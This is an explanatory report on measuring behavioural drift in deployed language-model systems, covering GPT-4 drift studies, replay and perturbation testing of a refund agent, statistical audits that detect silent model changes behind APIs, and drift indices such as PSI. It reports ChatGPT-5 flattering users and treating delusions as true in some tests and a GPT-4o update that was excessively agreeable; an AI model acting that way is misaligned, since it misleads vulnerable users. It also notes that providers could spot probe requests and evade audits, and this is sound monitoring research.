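The opinion survey has no right answers, so only a comparison of responses could reveal a change. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of the questions. Running the same version twice changed the answers to 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance alone does not explain the change. GPT-4 mostly stopped giving opinions, and its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The paper's figures for the visual puzzles conflict. The text reports identical output on more than 90% of them, while a caption reports that more than 60% of the output changed.

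The result that attracted the most attention was about prime numbers. The researchers asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it answered "composite" (not prime) 99.7% of the time.

Those figures come from the revised paper. The first version, published in July 2023, used 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected to this the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that many readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt. Developers regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a relatively inexpensive form of extra training, which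 can suppress a capability without removing it.

To test their explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at telling primes from composites and that only the guess had changed.

The revised paper includes composite numbers, and its results fit this account of GPT-4's behaviour in June well. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, as would one that always answered "prime". But GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March, which on such a set would require it to identify at least 68% of the composites correctly.

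The two tests used different composites, however. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, because a model can spot many of those with shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised paper includes some of them, such as 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441. In March, GPT-4 wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", and concluded that 4,323 is prime. The March version probably did better than blind guessing on easy composites, but its step-by-step working is poor evidence that it was testing for factors.

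The programming result depended on formatting. In June only 10.0% of GPT-4's solutions ran exactly as written, down from 52.0% in March. The June version had been adding marks that make code display neatly in a chat window but prevent it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper removes the extra text around the code before testing it. With that text removed, the share of GPT-4's solutions that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

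Formatting also had the opposite effect in the same paper. An agent built on GPT-4 searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In the paper's example, GPT-4 had found the right answer in March, but the software around it couldn't read the reply. Comparing the decisions that reach the customer is therefore a better way to detect drift in a whole product than comparing the model's own decisions. Checking one set against the other helps to locate the cause.

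In October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still held that there was no evidence of lost capability, although behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The critics and the researchers agreed that the behaviour had changed, and the change was enough to break a product built on the March version.

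### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

A conversation is harder to replay than a single question, because each message depends on the reply before it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. GPT-5 acted as the judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers. It flagged positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

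The researchers found the reversal mentioned earlier by comparing their own test from early October 2025 with mid-August results that the benchmark SpiralBench had published for the same openings. Both tests reached ChatGPT-5 under the same name through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. Negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October positive behaviour was ahead by a similar factor.

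ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both occasions, so a change in the simulated user or the judge probably did not cause the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain. The paper's average scores for ChatGPT-5 in October, which appear to come from human graders, are 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6 to one. Each test also had only 14 conversations, and only their opening messages matched. A slightly more flattering first reply could prompt a more excited second message from the simulated user, and the difference could then grow. Researchers could reduce this problem by storing conversations up to a certain point and comparing only the next reply.

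Both tests used a model name that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently runs. Even so, results from the API did not match those from the ordinary chat window. In October, ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window. An operator should therefore replay cases through the route its customers use.

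### Altering what should not matter

Replaying a request in only one wording can't show whether the system now treats the situation differently or only responds differently to that wording. The shop can write several versions of each request that differ only in ways that should not affect the decision. For example, it could write a polite and a rude version of 100 requests. If the agent treats the two versions differently in 4 cases in March and 15 in June, it has probably become more sensitive to tone.

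Comparing the polite and rude versions of a request will miss a change that affects both equally. If an agent starts refusing every request about a crushed parcel, both versions get the same decision. The shop therefore also has to compare each version's decision with the one the same version got before. It should not compare a polite request from March with a rude one from June, because it couldn't separate the effect of time from the effect of tone.

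Researchers have mostly used altered cases to test a system on a single date. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) alters clinical cases without changing their medical content, and applies McNemar's test to the number of cases on which all the human annotators, or all the language models, agree. This measures consensus, which can stay the same while the decisions reverse, as can disagreement between runs.

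A system can have a low flip rate between versions, or be consistent between runs, and still make bad decisions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) changes the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and counts how often the chosen answer changes. In one of its designs, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, and a separate step matches that text to the closest option in each ordering. This design guarantees a flip rate of zero, even when the answer is wrong.

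Altered versions of one case are not independent evidence. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions and worded each question six ways, for a total of 180 prompts per disposition. He treats the question as the unit in his statistics because answers to different wordings of it tend to move together. If the shop's 200 stored requests were 40 cases in five wordings each, the 18 flips towards approval could come from as few as four cases, and the probability of 0.02 would greatly overstate the evidence.

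A rewrite can also change the facts. A customer's "the screen was cracked when I opened the box" might become "the screen is cracked", which leaves open whether the customer dropped it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which studies how language models decide complaints against banks, scored its rewritten complaints to check for such changes. It also included rewrites that changed the content on purpose, to test whether the scores would register it. Versions meant to strengthen a complaint raised the evidence score by 5.6 standard deviations, measured against the usual spread between versions of the same complaint. The scoring could therefore detect a large change in content, but a small one like the cracked screen would be harder to detect.

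### Matching live cases

Live matching compares new requests with past ones that share the features relevant to the decision. The shop might record the reason for the return, the days since purchase, the price and whether the customer sent a photograph. The shop can then compare the agent's decision on each new request with its decision on the most similar baseline request. This covers customers' current requests, with live tools and the current date, and the shop does not have to run the agent again.

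Close matches become scarce as more features are compared. Five features with four values each make 1,024 combinations, while the shop gets only 200 requests a week. Broader categories produce more matches but hide differences within them. If "within 30 days" is one category, a request on day 2 matches a request on day 29. If customers start sending their requests later, the agent may seem to have become stricter when it has not.

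The shop can match requests only on what it has recorded. Two requests may both be recorded as "damaged, photograph attached" although one photograph shows a crushed box and the other a wine stain. Customers may also learn from each other which explanations work, so that June's requests are more persuasive than March's while every recorded feature is the same. A replay avoids this problem because it uses the same text and photograph both times. An operator who finds a change in live matches can therefore replay some of the older cases to see whether the agent now treats those differently too.

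Past decisions can influence new ones if the agent looks them up. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a customer who asks for a refund on a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update removed a mode the seller had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. The model received three past cases along with the request. When those cases were shown without their decisions, the model approved the refund in none of six attempts. Changing only the recorded decisions could change the model's own decision, which generally moved towards them.

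Two customers with identical requests can get different decisions because the agent retrieved different past cases. The retrieved cases are part of the system rather than the customer's situation, so a change in decisions over time that results from them is behavioural drift. Live matching could detect this drift, but a replay that supplied the original past cases would not. A chance run of approvals could in principle also lead to more approvals, as each one is added to the record that the agent consults.

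### Deciding what counts as similar

Whether two cases match always depends on a judgement about which features should matter, because no two requests are alike in every respect. Even a replayed request arrives on a different day. Suppose two customers report crushed parcels, and one of them has returned nine of her last ten orders. Approving one request and refusing the other is inconsistent if the shop thinks return history is irrelevant, but not if it thinks that history is a fair reason for suspicion. The agent's records can show whether it uses return history, but not whether it should.

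*Same Facts, Different Remedy* has a table classifying which features should affect a decision. The evidence, the severity of the harm and the legal basis should affect it, but spelling, politeness and emotional intensity should not. Features such as clarity and chronology may affect only the procedure. By the same reasoning, the refund agent could ask a customer to clarify a confused request but should not refuse it for being confused. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the table lists the writer's confidence as irrelevant, but a shop might reasonably doubt a customer who seems unsure how an item broke.

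Kaplan tried to avoid such arguments by keeping only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. This makes the results easier to defend, but it probably also excludes many borderline cases, where a small change in the system is most likely to flip the decision. The shop could include borderline cases in its replay set without agreeing on the right answers, since measuring the flip rate only requires using the same cases on both dates.

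For altered and live cases, the shop should decide which features matter before it looks at the decisions. Any two requests differ in some way, so someone who chooses the relevant features afterwards can explain away every flip. If the shop later changes its policy to count return history, it should keep the original matches and record the date of the change.

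## Can an outsider tell that the model behind a service has been changed?

A shop that replays its stored requests can learn whether its agent now makes different decisions about them, but not whether the provider has changed the model. If the shop rents the model, it sees only the service's outputs, and must judge from them whether today's model is the one it tested in March. Researchers have built statistical tests for this, and the cheapest can run every hour for less than a dollar a year.

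Providers' own labels don't reliably show whether a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the most detailed label they could find, the system_fingerprint field that OpenAI returns with its replies. They collected 69,600 observations for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those that contain a fixed release date, pointed to a stable enough configuration. A fixed name therefore doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same, but a new label doesn't show that behaviour has drifted, because it may reflect new serving software.

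An outsider can also run a standard set of test questions at regular intervals. The DailyBench project did this four times a day for five models, but it cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service's replies follow the same probability distribution as a reference model's. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the model's weights, a copy that the observer runs.

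Counting how often each complete reply occurs would not work, because a reply of 50 tokens may never occur twice in a small sample. The test instead uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two replies are. The kernel that worked best lines up two replies and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

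Here y and y′ are independent replies from P, z and z′ are independent replies from Q, and E means the average. If P and Q are the same, replies from different samples are as similar on average as replies from the same sample, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose each reply is a single word, either "approve" or "refuse", and the model answers "approve" 80% of the time in March and 60% in June. Two March replies match with probability 0.68, two June replies with probability 0.52, and one reply from each month with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

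Comparing replies position by position can miss differences between models. Suppose one model writes "approved gladly" half the time and "refused sadly" the other half, while another writes "approved sadly" and "refused gladly" equally often. The two models never give the same reply, but both use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss some differences, but they prefer it because it needs fewer samples than kernels without this weakness.

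To run the test, an observer collects about 10 replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the reference model and the service, and calculates the MMD using only pairs of replies to the same prompt. The observer then pools the replies and repeatedly divides them at random into two groups, recalculating the MMD each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the original, the probability of getting such a result if the model were unchanged is about 0.003. An observer who can run the reference model freely can instead draw many pairs of samples from it and calculate the MMD for each pair, which shows how much the MMD varies when the model is the same.

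Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Others had been quantized, which means their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. With 250 replies from each side and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median probability of detecting the alteration was 77.4%. Results varied greatly between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama-3.1 70B, but only 8% of the time in the smaller Llama-3.1 8B.

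The test can detect a change even when the prompts are unrelated to it. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code for just 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one provider. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and all served versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from the text Meta's weights produced at both full and half precision, since a provider could reasonably use either. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. On the Wikipedia prompts, text from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than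 $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

These results compare services with published weights at roughly one date, so they don't show how often a service changes. Other researchers had less success with the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. When a provider sent 20% of the requests for a larger model to a substitute, the test did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative test for models with public weights and reports that it detects such partial substitution more often.

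### Following the probabilities of one token

Some services will return log probabilities, or logprobs, along with the text of a reply. These are the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. Chauvin and colleagues use them to look for changes in the model, with the single letter "x" as the prompt and a reply of one token.

If the probability that a reply begins with a particular word falls from 80% to 75%, an observer who counts first words needs about 1,100 replies from before the change, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An observer who receives logprobs can see the word's logprob fall from −0.22 to −0.29. However, logprobs also fluctuate between identical requests to an unchanged model, because of the batching and rounding described earlier.

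The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send "x" several times on each date and record the logprobs of the top tokens. The benchmark tests used 10 requests per date.
2. If a token appears in some lists but not others, give it the lowest logprob in each list that lacks it. Its true value cannot be higher than that.
3. Average each token's logprob over the requests from each date.
4. Calculate S, the average absolute difference between the two dates' figures over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i.
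5. Shuffle the requests between the dates many times to find out how often chance alone gives an S at least as large.

The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change this method can find. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, some barely different from the original. The alterations include fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, setting some weights to zero and adding random noise to the weights. The first tests used five models with up to 8 billion weights each.

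The researchers rate each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison between an original and an altered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen comparison of an original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

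The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. Nobody confirmed the changes. The paper names four providers that the researchers contacted. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

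The search for live changes was probably much less sensitive than the benchmark tests. It compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule kept false alarms down, but it would have missed small changes and models that changed slightly every day.

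The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. A provider could also recognize a stream of requests for "x" and keep giving the old answer. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for customers using OpenRouter, which makes such requests more expensive.

### Looking for prompts with two leading tokens

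An observer without logprobs can still detect very small changes by choosing the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely first token.

The idea follows from the temperature formula given earlier. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming first, and their scores differ by d. At temperature T, the higher-scoring one appears with probability

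p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

If a change to the model shifts the gap by a small amount ε, p moves by about ε·p(1 − p)/T. The random variation in a single reply has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

ε² × p(1 − p)/T²

The higher this is, the fewer requests an observer needs. The table shows the part of it that depends on the prompt and the temperature, p(1 − p)/T².

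| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

When two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−d/T), much faster than T², so the signal vanishes. At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of 0.05 in the gap takes a tied pair from 50:50 to about 99:1, while a token that leads by 1 still appears practically every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tokens, except when a change moves all the tied scores by the same amount, because they then stay tied.

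Exact ties should almost never occur between scores with unlimited precision. But computers round the scores, and the rounding varies with server load, so near-ties behave like ties in practice. At temperature zero, both tokens appear because of this variation. Slower routines can remove the variation, so a provider that adopted them would probably also remove most border inputs at temperature zero.

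To find border inputs, the observer sends very short prompts, ideally one token long, three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps any prompt that produces more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three requests will reveal both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two requests. The extra request per prompt makes little difference to the total number of requests, because the observer has to test more prompts if each gets only two. By the paper's formula, the saving is two thirds of a request for each border input found.

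The observer then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline. To check for a change later, the observer sends five prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and compares how often each first token appears with the baseline.

Three requests per prompt are too few for an observer to raise an alarm whenever one of the tied tokens fails to appear. An unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row on a tied prompt with probability 0.25, and does so on at least one of five prompts about 76% of the time. The researchers therefore average a measure of distance over the prompts. For each prompt, they add up the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares and halve the total. With a 50:50 baseline, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17.

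### Results on commercial endpoints

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. This part of the study measured how common border inputs are, not how often models change.

| Search | At least one border input | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 95 (73%) | 86 (66%) |
| 2,000 prompts | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000 prompts, including endpoints that must reason first | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

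Reasoning models cost more to test because the observer pays for the reasoning that comes before the answer. Two endpoints hid that reasoning completely, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. They also left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the percentages may not hold for the most expensive models.

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. Even when two providers serve the same model, their border inputs overlap only moderately. In an earlier search, the researchers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon's. An observer therefore has to search each endpoint separately.

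The monitoring used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had border inputs. The researchers checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two of the other changes may be related to a DeepSeek redirection in the same changelog, although they occurred at other providers.

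Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies followed different endpoints, and most of the changes are unconfirmed, so the higher rate could reflect less stable services, a more sensitive method or more false alarms. The four-day rule can also miss brief changes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, which OpenAI withdrew within four days.

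### How the methods compare

Both Chauvin papers use TinyChange, but their scores are not directly comparable because the 2026 version has nine models instead of five and includes both smaller and larger changes. The table gives the AUC and the estimated cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| | Model equality testing | Log probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer needs | Text of replies | Logprobs | First token, at very low temperature |
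| Requests per check | 250 in the 2025 tests | 10 | 15 |
| 2025 benchmark | 0.670, $146 | 0.915, $0.14 | Not tested |
| 2026 benchmark | 0.88, $67 | Slightly better than border inputs | 0.90, $2.20 |

Chauvin and colleagues claim that border inputs cut the yearly cost 30-fold, from $67 to $2.20. At $2.20 a year, model equality testing scored only 0.61. It did much better in the 2026 tests than in the 2025 tests, partly because the researchers also ran it at temperature zero and tried several settings. The 2025 comparison therefore probably understates what it can do.

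The 2025 tests also included a simpler method of asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the accuracy on each. It scored 0.878, with an uncertainty range that overlaps considerably with that of the log probability score. But it cost $332 a year, so log probability tracking has a much clearer advantage over this method in cost than in accuracy.

Logprobs are generally the best choice for an observer who has access to them. Without logprobs, border inputs are the best of the three for frequent checks, if the service allows a very low temperature and the search finds such inputs. Model equality testing suits occasional audits better because it can use the customer's own kinds of prompt and compare whole replies.

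### What a detected change means for the customer

All three tests can react to a change in serving software even if the weights stay the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that differences in providers' software could make the MMD between copies of the same model quite large, even at a reputable provider. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text, as the probabilities hadn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects output. Such changes can be serious, as Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 showed, but many will not affect a shop's refunds.

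The size of the statistical difference is only a rough guide to its practical importance. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had similar accuracy but a large MMD, often because both failed most problems but in different ways.

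Border inputs help explain why a test can detect a change that no customer would notice. At low temperature, a shift of 0.05 turned a tied prompt from 50:50 into 99:1. If the refund agent runs at a temperature of 1 and the logit for "approve" is 1 higher than the logit for "refuse", it approves about 73% of the time, and the same shift would change this by only about one percentage point.

Making a test ignore harmless changes can also make it miss real ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, add default instructions or discourage repeated words. The researchers generated text under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each of four combinations of model and request settings. They then set the alarm thresholds so that each configuration should cause no more than about 5% false alarms. With 200 requests, an adapted version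 of model equality testing then had no measurable power to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. In a separate check, a version closer to the original test also failed, even when the provider sent 25% of requests to another model.

*API-TAIL* proposes a test that adjusts for differences affecting the whole batch, then counts replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. Against the main substitute in each of the four combinations, the test detected 10% substitution with a probability between 33% and 100%. It requires the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it if the developer keeps them private.

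The shop can keep the tests sensitive and replay its 200 stored requests when one raises an alarm. If the flip rate is no higher than the noise floor, the change probably has little effect on those kinds of request. The shop should also replay the stored requests on a regular schedule, because a test that sends "x" straight to the provider would not detect a change in the shop's own instructions, the agent's memories or the order database.

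## How is observed behaviour compared with what was expected?

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its agent is treating this week's live requests as it would have at launch. The shop has no earlier decisions on those same requests, so it needs a prediction or requirement to compare the agent's behaviour against. The difference between that expectation and what the agent did is the expected-versus-observed gap. The meaning of the gap depends on where the expectation came from.

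| Source of the expectation | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| A statistical model of the system's past decisions | The system decides differently from before |
| A written rule | The system is not doing what it was told, perhaps since launch |
| A forecast from tests before release | The forecast was wrong, or something has changed since |
| The system's own stated confidence | The system is right more or less often than it claims |

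Only the model of past decisions measures behavioural drift directly. For the others, the sign of drift is a change over time in the gap between observed and expected behaviour.

### A model of past decisions

Surgeons have a similar problem, because their results depend on how ill their patients are as well as on how well they operate. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe a way to separate the two. A statistical model uses the patient's age, illnesses and type of operation to estimate pᵢ, the probability of a complication in operation i. Afterwards, yᵢ is 1 if a complication occurred and 0 if it did not. The observed-minus-expected total is

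O − E = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

If a patient has a 20% risk of a complication, a complication adds 0.8 to the total and an operation without one subtracts 0.2. Statisticians call this case-mix adjustment because it accounts for the kinds of case that arrive. Cordier and colleagues applied it to 45 surgeons in Lyon, using risk models built from operations the same group performed in a different period. "Expected" therefore meant the group's usual results, not the best that surgery could achieve.

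The shop can use the same method with approvals instead of complications. Suppose it sorts its 1,000 launch requests and 500 live requests into three kinds.

| Kind of request | Number at launch | Approved at launch | Number now | Expected approvals | Actual approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged on arrival | 400 | 90% | 225 | 202.5 | 205 |
| Faulty after use | 400 | 50% | 175 | 87.5 | 113 |
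| No longer wanted | 200 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 500 | 310 | 340 |

Here the model is just the approval rate at launch for each kind of request. With more features of each request, the shop could fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns them into a probability of approval.

The agent approved 30 more requests than expected. If it has not changed and its decisions are independent, the variance of the number of approvals is

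Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 225 × 0.09 + 175 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.16 = 80

The standard deviation is the square root of 80, or about 8.9, so the gap is 3.4 standard deviations. A gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

The approval rate has risen 8 points, from 60% to 68%. Applying the approval rates from launch to the current mix of requests gives an expected rate of 62%, so 2 of the 8 points come from customers sending more damaged goods and fewer faulty ones. The other 6 come from a change in how the agent decides. Most of that change concerns faulty goods, where the agent now approves 65% of requests instead of 50%. The shop could check this by replaying matched faulty-goods cases.

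The figure of 3.4 is somewhat too high, however. The paper *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* uses the same variance formula for deaths in hospital, on the assumption that the expected number has negligible error. That assumption is reasonable for a model built from a very large number of cases, but the shop estimated its launch rates from only 1,000. Allowing for the error in those rates raises the variance from 80 to about 119 and reduces the gap to 2.8 standard deviations. A gap this large would still occur by chance only about six times in 1,000.

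The decisions may not be independent either, for example if the agent looks up its own past decisions. The number of approvals will then vary more than the formula predicts. The shop can check this with a null test. It runs the model on batches of launch requests that it did not use to build it, and checks whether the gaps centre on zero and vary about as much as the formula predicts.

Surgeons usually plot the difference between observed and expected outcomes as a running total. A run of good outcomes can hide a later run of bad ones in that total, so Cordier and colleagues add a formal alarm rule to the chart.

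### Distances between two sets of decisions

Observed-minus-expected counts follow one action at a time. To compare approvals, refusals and escalations together, the shop can calculate a distance between two probability distributions. Let bₐ be the share of decisions that were action a at launch and cₐ the share now. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(c‖b) = Σ cₐ ln(cₐ/bₐ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Otherwise, its value can depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose the agent's decisions have moved from 60% approvals, 30% refusals and 10% escalations at launch to 68%, 22% and 10% now. The divergence of the current shares from the launch shares is 0.0169, while the divergence of the launch shares from the current ones is 0.0179. If the agent starts giving partial refunds, which it never did at launch, the divergence of the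 current shares from the launch shares becomes infinite because the formula divides by a launch share of zero.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with m, the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(c‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For the shop it is 0.0043.

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI), which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions:

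PSI = Σ (cₐ − bₐ) ln(cₐ/bₐ)

| Action | Launch | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 68% | 0.08 × ln(0.68/0.60) = 0.010 |
| Refuse | 30% | 22% | −0.08 × ln(0.22/0.30) = 0.025 |
| Escalate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.035 |

Refusals contribute more than approvals, although both moved by 8 points, because 8 points is a larger part of 30% than of 60%.

### Where the 0.1 threshold comes from

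By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 is a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 means a major change. The shop's index of 0.035 therefore counts as stable. If escalations stayed at 10%, approvals would have to rise 13 points, to 73%, before the index reached 0.1.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis wanted to know whether a bank's current applicants still resembled those used to build its scoring model. He gave the thresholds in an example, without tying them to a particular size of change or to the number of applicants. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a doctoral thesis by Yurdakul (2018), also objects that people use them without considering the rates of false alarms and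 missed changes.

Those rates depend heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed and the baseline shares are known exactly, the sample size multiplied by the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. For the shop, 500 × 0.035 is about 17.4, and with two degrees of freedom the probability of a result at least this large is about 0.0002. Allowing for error in the launch shares raises that probability to about 0.003, so the result is still very unlikely to be due to chance. With three categories, a known baseline and 60 requests, the index exceeds 0.1 by chance about once in 20 times. With 500 requests, it exceeds only 0.012 that often.

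Potgieter and colleagues showed in simulations how fixed thresholds fail. With 50 cases in ten equally likely categories and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials, so a bank would often have rebuilt a sound model. With 500 cases and a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of trials. They count this as a failure too, which is less convincing because a true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the range that calls for investigation, so an index that stays below 0.25 is working as Lewis intended.

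Significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time, so it would be statistically significant even though hardly any bank would care about it.

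One solution is to decide in advance how large a change is acceptable. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the share of any category has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 points. The shop's approval rate rose 8 points with a standard error of about 2, so there is strong evidence that it changed but much weaker evidence that it changed by more than 5 points.

Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't grow with sample size. It divides the change in each category by √(bₐ(1 − bₐ)), the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome at the baseline rate, then averages the results, weighted by the baseline shares. They suggest that a change above 0.1 matters in practice. The shop's value is 0.15, which is a substantial change by this rule, although the agent is stable by Lewis's. Their simplest measure is the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two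 shares for each action and adds them up. Here it is 0.60 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.92, which is much easier to explain to a shop manager than an index of 0.035.

Like the overall approval rate, these distances react to a change in the mix of requests. This matters less to a bank that applies the index to its applicants, because it wants to detect changes in them. If the current mix of requests would have produced 62% approvals, 28% refusals and 10% escalations at launch, the shop should compare the current decisions with those shares instead. The index then falls from 0.035 to 0.020.

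### Conformance to a written rule

Suppose the shop's instructions require the agent to escalate every request for more than £200. Of the 500 live requests, 40 are above that amount, and the agent decides nine of them itself. It has broken the rule in 22.5% of the cases where the rule applies. Dividing by all 500 requests would give 1.8%, but that figure would rise if customers bought more expensive goods, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

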